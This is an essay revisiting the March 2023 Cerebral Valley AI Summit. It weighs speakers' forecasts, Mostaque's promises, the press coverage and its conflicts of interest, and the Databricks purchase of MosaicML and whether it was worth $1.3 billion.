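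Jasper, which sold marketing copy written largely by OpenAI's models, was the obvious test of Yang's forecast among the companies on the programme. It cut staff in July 2023, less than four months after its president spoke at the summit. Tome gave up its presentation maker in 2025 and turned to sales software. Both had sold something that ChatGPT could soon do reasonably well. Replit also came to rely heavily on other companies' models, but it gave customers a place to write, run and publish their programs, which was harder for a chatbot to replace. Yang's forecast still has years to run, but so far it has held only for products that do much more than pass on a model's text.

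By the New York edition in June 2024, opinion had moved closer to Yang's. Newcomer's *The Download from Cerebral Valley New York* reported that attention was shifting to applications and that OpenAI was no longer the "elephant in the room" it had been in San Francisco. But each new model could still upset product companies' plans, and one speaker wished for "a little bit of stability at the model layer" so that companies could plan what to build.

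### Computing power

The speakers apparently said little about compute, although their companies depended on it. Mostaque came closest when he said that AI companies team up with partners who can provide scale "because you won't be able to build scale in time". The Verge reported this remark in a passage about reaching customers, so "scale" may have meant a large audience as much as a large supply of chips.

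Either way, Mostaque's advice was good. OpenAI already had Microsoft, and Anthropic got billions of dollars and the use of data centres from Amazon and Google. Adept joined Amazon on less equal terms, and Google hired the founders of Character.AI in August 2024. But the advice is hard to reconcile with the hope that AI would spread power more widely, because the partners who could provide scale were the same few large companies.

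The Verge's reporter heard much more talk about chips in the hallway. Startups were struggling to rent enough cloud computing, and Amazon was working hard to ease its own shortage. The reporter expected the bottleneck to start letting up later in 2023, which was a little early. Nvidia's H100, the chip most in demand for training, remained scarce for the rest of the year, and waiting times didn't fall noticeably until 2024. Oracle was already advertising large clusters of H100s in Newcomer's write-up of the summit.

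One founder in the hallway was adapting "billions of dollars in dormant crypto mining GPUs" for AI companies. The chips were idle because Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, had switched in September 2022 to a system that needs no mining. The idea was sensible for running small models, but less so for training large ones. Many mining cards have little memory and slow connections to one another, which doesn't matter for mining but matters a great deal when thousands of chips have to train one model together. CoreWeave, a former Ethereum miner, did become a major supplier of AI computing, but mainly by buying new Nvidia chips.

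Compute may also help explain why Delangue's boldest forecast came true late. Hugging Face had distributed the model behind a popular and rather horrible video of Will Smith eating spaghetti. Delangue predicted on stage that video models would match the quality of ChatGPT's text within a "few months". A video contains far more data than a page of text, so making a good one takes much more processing. OpenAI showed Sora, the first video model that many people found convincing, in February 2024, almost eleven months after the summit, and released it to the public that December. It is impossible to say exactly how late the forecast was, because "the same quality" is too vague a standard.

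### Mostaque's promises

Asked whether AI was in a bubble, Mostaque said, "Of course not. This is bigger than 5G or self-driving cars." But an important technology can still be in a bubble. The internet was bigger than either, and investors in internet companies still lost fortunes in 2000 because the shares were overpriced. Mostaque also had a financial reason to sound confident. Fortune (2023) had reported that month that Stability AI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $4 billion, up from about $1 billion the previous autumn.

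Mostaque said he would take Stability AI public ("I'm going to IPO") and promised to make it one of the biggest and best companies in the world. He didn't rule out a partnership with Apple. When Newcomer asked about the business model, Mostaque said it would become properly visible "in a year or two when I give away all my secrets". After the interview, The Verge's reporter watched him walk straight over to Ron Conway, a well-known startup investor.

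His conviction impressed some of the audience. Others, whom Newcomer called well connected, said off the record that they didn't believe him. Newcomer found him "short on specifics and big on promises". Anonymous doubts are weak evidence, and some of the doubters may have had money in competing companies. But there was a fair reason to doubt him, because he was raising money and couldn't yet explain how his company would earn any.

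By July 2023 Mostaque was telling analysts at the bank UBS that AI would be the "biggest bubble of all time" and that it "hasn't even started yet", according to The Decoder's *Emad Mostaque predicts "massive market" for AI*. This is technically consistent with his statement in March that there was no bubble, but the prediction would have been useful to the investors at the summit.

Mostaque resigned on 23 March 2024, just under a year after the summit. Fortune (2024) described a bitter break with Stability AI's main investors, Coatue and Lightspeed, and wrote that staff had sometimes been unable to find him. One of the summit's interviewers had come from Coatue. The company considered a sale before new investors and managers took over. In December 2024, according to Fortune (2024), its new chief executive, Prem Akkaraju, reported "triple digit growth" but declined to give the revenue. The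 growth could therefore have been from a very small base. By then the business consisted of an API and licences. Mostaque's timetable for revealing a business model was about right, but others were running the company by then, and he never took it public.

### Who leads now

No company in late 2026 has a lead like the one OpenAI had in March 2023. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. D'Angelo, Chase and Moore were right to expect serious competition, and Parr was right that Google had the data and the people to catch up. As late as December 2023, Newcomer's *Watch the Full Cerebral Valley AI Summit* listed "Who can compete with OpenAI?" among the unanswered questions.

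Anthropic gained the most. Newcomer recalled in 2026 that it was worth about $5 billion when Daniela Amodei spoke at the summit. The Verge reported that in a survey at the November 2025 edition, more attendees wanted to buy shares in Anthropic than in OpenAI, even though most expected OpenAI to top a popular ranking of models the next year. Bubbles were again discussed there, but *AI Leaders Tout Agents & Wave Off Bubble Fears* (Renbarger, Weber and Dotan, 2025) found little worry about a crash among the founders and investors, and some of the investors suggested embracing the bubble.

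Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, the first major AI laboratory to do so. It raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares were sold at $83 in the offering, opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, put the company's closing value at roughly $1.75 trillion, about 350 times the 2023 figure. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gave a much lower valuation at almost the same share price, probably because the two reports counted different sets of shares. The increase is enormous either way, but it doesn't settle the argument about a bubble. CBS News quoted an observer who attributed the day's swings partly to "wildly different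 opinions" about how profitable Anthropic would be.

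## Press coverage and the deal that began at dinner

Bloomberg also focused on the supposed bubble. Its headline paired Mostaque's denial of a bubble with the claim that GPT-4 "is the best therapist". The article opened with Stability AI's funding talks and the $10 billion that had gone into OpenAI, and Newcomer reprinted that opening the next day. But less than seven weeks later, Mostaque gave the interview that 20VC published as *Why the AI Bubble Will Be Bigger Than The Dot Com Bubble* (2023).

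Alex Heath, who wrote The Verge's newsletter Command Line, was more interested in the mood. He wrote most about the pause letter, people's private fears and the case for open models, and he was "frankly amazed" that nobody on stage had much to say about copyright. He also thought AI had revived San Francisco. One founder was flying in from Toronto several times a month, and Deepa Seetharaman, a Wall Street Journal reporter, told Heath during a coffee break that the rest of tech felt "black and white" by comparison.

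TechCrunch wrote mainly about the city. *‘There’s too much opportunity’ in Cerebral Valley* (Mascarenhas, 2023) began with Evan Buhler, a former startup lawyer who had moved to Hayes Valley three months earlier to start an AI company. Buhler expected the neighbourhood to become "the economic and spiritual center of San Francisco", though he had reason to be optimistic because he was at the summit to promote his startup. Mascarenhas also mentioned a more mundane explanation for the attention, that San Francisco needed some good press.

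Insider offered three takeaways and listed data privacy and inflated valuations among the topics. It reported "dozens" of enthusiasts in its headline, while other reports put the crowd at about 200. Charles Hudson, writing as an investor, was especially struck by the open-source founders.

These accounts hardly contradict one another, but Bloomberg emphasised valuations and The Verge emphasised extinction. Heath's notes, the fullest of the outside reports, don't mention MosaicML, the startup whose sale later made the event famous. The omission is understandable, since the company's chief executive wasn't on the programme and nobody yet knew there would be a sale.

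### How far to trust the accounts

Newcomer was reporting on his own conference, for which he had sold the tickets and sponsorships, and he ran messages from Samsung Next and Oracle between his takeaways. Heath called him "my friend Eric Newcomer" and told readers to subscribe to his newsletter. Both men were still critical in places. Heath said Mostaque had come "to beat his chest", and Newcomer reported guests' doubts about Mostaque, his biggest attraction. The more likely bias is towards making the day seem important, which suited Newcomer and everybody there with something to sell.

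The investors' conflicts were more serious. Greylock's Saam Motamedi appeared beside David Luan, whose company his firm had backed, but at least Newcomer was asking the questions. In each of the four sessions that investors ran, the interviewer had a tie to at least one guest's company:

- Miles Grimshaw's firm, Benchmark, backed Quora and was about to back LangChain.
- Caryn Marooney's firm, Coatue, had invested in both Jasper and Runway. It had also backed Stability AI, Runway's rival, as Mathews and Garfinkle (2024), in *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder*, reported.
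- Konstantine Buhler's firm, Sequoia, had invested in Kumo, though not at that point in Anthropic.
- John Curtius had recently left Tiger Global, an investor in Databricks, to start Cedar.

An investor whose firm owns part of Jasper has little reason to ask in public whether ChatGPT will take Jasper's customers, which was the most useful question to ask the company in March 2023. Investors can still ask good questions, and they often know the business better than reporters do.

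Recordings partly remedy this, because viewers can judge the answers for themselves. Newcomer released six of the eleven confirmed sessions as podcasts. The other five seem to survive only as video: D'Angelo and Chase, the Jasper and Runway session, the investor panel, and the two panels of early-stage founders. Written coverage is poorest for the founder panels, which had seven speakers, none of whom the main accounts quote by name. Heath quotes unnamed founders from early in the day, including one who said the term "generative AI" wasn't a thing until her company's second week. She may well have said it on stage, since a founder panel opened the programme.

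### How Databricks bought MosaicML

MosaicML sold software for training models from scratch, the expensive step that Databricks had skipped when it made Dolly. A customer could train a model on its own data and keep the result, or start from a model that MosaicML had trained. The company was two years old, with 62 employees and $64 million in venture funding, and its customers included Replit and the Allen Institute for AI. It also gave some models away, including MPT-7B, which had been downloaded more than 3.3 million times, according to Orrick's *Databricks Acquires Generative AI Platform MosaicML for $1.3B* (2023).

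MosaicML's selling point was low cost. According to its pitch deck, its software could train Stable Diffusion for less than $50,000. This was impressive, but Stability AI and others had already published the model's design, and repeating their work was much cheaper than developing it.

The fullest account of the sale is *Databricks wasn't looking to buy, and MosaicML wasn't selling* (Beltran, 2023), a Fortune article based largely on interviews with the two chief executives. Naveen Rao of MosaicML had sold an earlier company, the chip designer Nervana, to Intel for $408 million and then run Intel's AI work until 2020. He and Ali Ghodsi of Databricks knew of each other but first met on 30 March, at a dinner at the restaurant Rich Table after the summit. Neither wanted to build a consumer app. They talked about how companies buy cloud services and about their customers' security concerns, and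 they exchanged phone numbers.

On 19 April Replit announced that it was using both companies to train language models. Ghodsi, who had been reading up on Rao, joked that MosaicML was stealing his customers. He later said on stage that he had also noticed an employee he respected trying out MosaicML, and that the employee strongly recommended it.

One Friday in early May, Ghodsi told Chris Hecht, who ran Databricks' acquisitions, that he was interested in MosaicML. Hecht replied that the company was "on fire" and that he should bid that weekend. Ghodsi texted Rao to suggest a video call, which they held on the Monday. (Beltran gives the dates as 7 and 10 May, but 7 May 2023 was a Sunday, so 5 and 8 May are more likely.) Ghodsi talked for about half an hour, expecting a polite refusal. Rao answered that he had turned down everyone else, that Databricks was the only buyer that made sense, and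 that the only question was the price.

Rao had disliked the politics at Intel and didn't want to work for a big company again. He said it reassured him that Ghodsi had sent the video link himself, without going through layers of assistants.

They negotiated for three weeks without bankers. Ghodsi meant to start at $500 million and walk away at $800 million. Rao kept saying that he loved Databricks but that others on his side were less keen. He said MosaicML could raise money at a valuation above $1 billion, which was believable because Character.AI had done so that year without revenue. He also compared the deal to Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, two of the industry's most successful acquisitions. The sale of Rao's earlier company, Nervana, had turned out less well, since Intel dropped its chips within four years of buying it.

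Ghodsi spent most of a family holiday in the Bahamas on the phone about the deal. On 29 May he signed a term sheet, a summary of the main terms, for $1.3 billion, more than 60% above the most he had planned to pay. The companies announced the deal on 26 June, the week of Databricks' annual conference, and completed it in July.

In *The inside story of how one of the biggest A.I. deals*, a newsletter about the article, Beltran (2023) liked to think that "serendipity" had brought the two men together. Her earlier report, *Databricks says it’s buying MosaicML in a bid to ‘democratize A.I.’* (Beltran, 2023), makes the meeting look less decisive. In it, Ghodsi said the companies had been partners for about a year. They also shared customers, and Hecht clearly knew all about MosaicML when Ghodsi raised it. Databricks might well have made an offer without the dinner. But Rao was turning other buyers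 away, and it probably helped that he had met Ghodsi and liked him.

### Was it worth $1.3 billion?

MosaicML had about $20 million in annual recurring revenue, the amount its customers had committed to pay per year, so the $1.3 billion price was 65 times revenue. The Information compared this with deals for other business software companies, which were priced at less than ten times the next year's revenue. The two multiples aren't directly comparable, because using next year's revenue makes a fast-growing company look cheaper. If MosaicML's revenue had tripled in a year, the price would still have been about 22 times the new figure, more than double the usual rate.

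Ghodsi answered that Databricks paid in shares, priced at its 2021 valuation of $38 billion. Startup valuations had fallen a long way since then. The Information calculated that if Databricks was worth half as much, MosaicML had cost about $650 million, or 32.5 times revenue. This was a fair point in June 2023, but in September new investors valued Databricks at $43 billion, so the shares were probably worth roughly what the companies had said.

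He also told VentureBeat that customers had been asking for months how to build and own their own models, and that MosaicML kept coming up as the company that helped people do this. Databricks had thousands of business customers and a large sales force, so it could hope to sell MosaicML's product far faster than MosaicML could. In that case, the $20 million was a poor guide to what the product would earn.

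Cloud Wars, a trade publication, called the price "hefty" and noted that investors had last valued MosaicML at $222 million, about a sixth of what Databricks paid. It suggested that part of the money was for the engineers. If all of it was, Databricks paid about $21 million per employee. The price included retention packages, which suggests that Databricks cared a lot about keeping them.

Databricks got a team that could train large models. In March 2024 it released DBRX, an open model that cost about $10 million to train and was briefly among the best available. Within a month Meta overtook it with Llama 3, which was free to download. Few customers needed to train a model from scratch when they could adapt one that good, and Databricks gradually stopped competing to build general models. In December 2025 Ghodsi told Fortune (2025) that AI with general knowledge was "a commodity" and that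 the hard part was getting it to understand a company's private data. Databricks now sells tools for that, including Agent Bricks, a platform for building AI agents. The MosaicML team's experience was useful for this work, but this work isn't what the two men described when they announced the deal.

The sale turned out very well for MosaicML's owners, who received shares worth about 3.4% of Databricks at the agreed price. Fortune (2025) put Databricks' value at $134 billion in December 2025, which would make a stake of that size worth about $4.6 billion, or somewhat less given the new shares Databricks had since issued. The purchase therefore cost Databricks more than it seemed to at the time.

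Rao ran AI at Databricks until September 2025, when he left to found Unconventional AI, which is trying to design computers that need far less energy. That December it raised $475 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion, before it had anything to sell. In the same month Ghodsi said at a Fortune conference that companies worth billions "with zero revenue" were clearly a bubble. Unconventional AI fits that description, though he didn't name it.

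### The summit's reputation

Business Insider called the summit "the AI conference that spawned a $1.3 billion deal", and Newcomer used the phrase himself. He put Ghodsi and Rao first on the programme of the second summit, in November 2023, where they retold the story of the deal to more than 300 people. Rao said that by the time of the video call "you kind of know he's going to pop the question".

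They also defended open models that specialise in particular tasks, and denied that general-purpose systems would take over everything. Ghodsi called proposals to restrict open models "horrible, horrendous". According to Newcomer, Rao said that cost alone would prevent any existential risk for a long time. This was an odd argument from him, because his company's business was making training cheaper. Cost has since done little to hold back the most powerful systems, as the largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI.

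Later advertising for the summit referred to more than one deal. Newcomer promised a tradition of "billion dollar deals, billion dollar investments" in *We're Back. The Cerebral Valley AI Summit Will Bring Together Leaders*, which announced the November 2025 edition. *Igor Babuschkin + Founders of Legora, Factory, Fireworks AI, Etched & Crosby* (Renbarger, 2026), written for the eighth edition, mentioned "billion-dollar exits" and nine-figure funding rounds. There may have been others, but the MosaicML sale is the only deal that Newcomer's announcements identify. Newcomer also wrote in 2026 that Ghodsi had bought "a unicorn startup" out of the first event. A unicorn is a private company worth at least $1 billion, and MosaicML became one only because of the price Ghodsi paid.

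The reputation is worth money to Newcomer. Tickets for the eighth edition cost $1,299, but founders paid $199, and people in professional services or business development, who mostly come to find clients, paid $2,999. The people with the most to gain from a chance meeting therefore paid the most.

Newcomer scheduled that edition for 12 November 2026 in San Francisco, with Ghodsi and Dario Amodei among the main speakers. The announcements don't establish that it went ahead as planned or that Ghodsi retold the story of the dinner.
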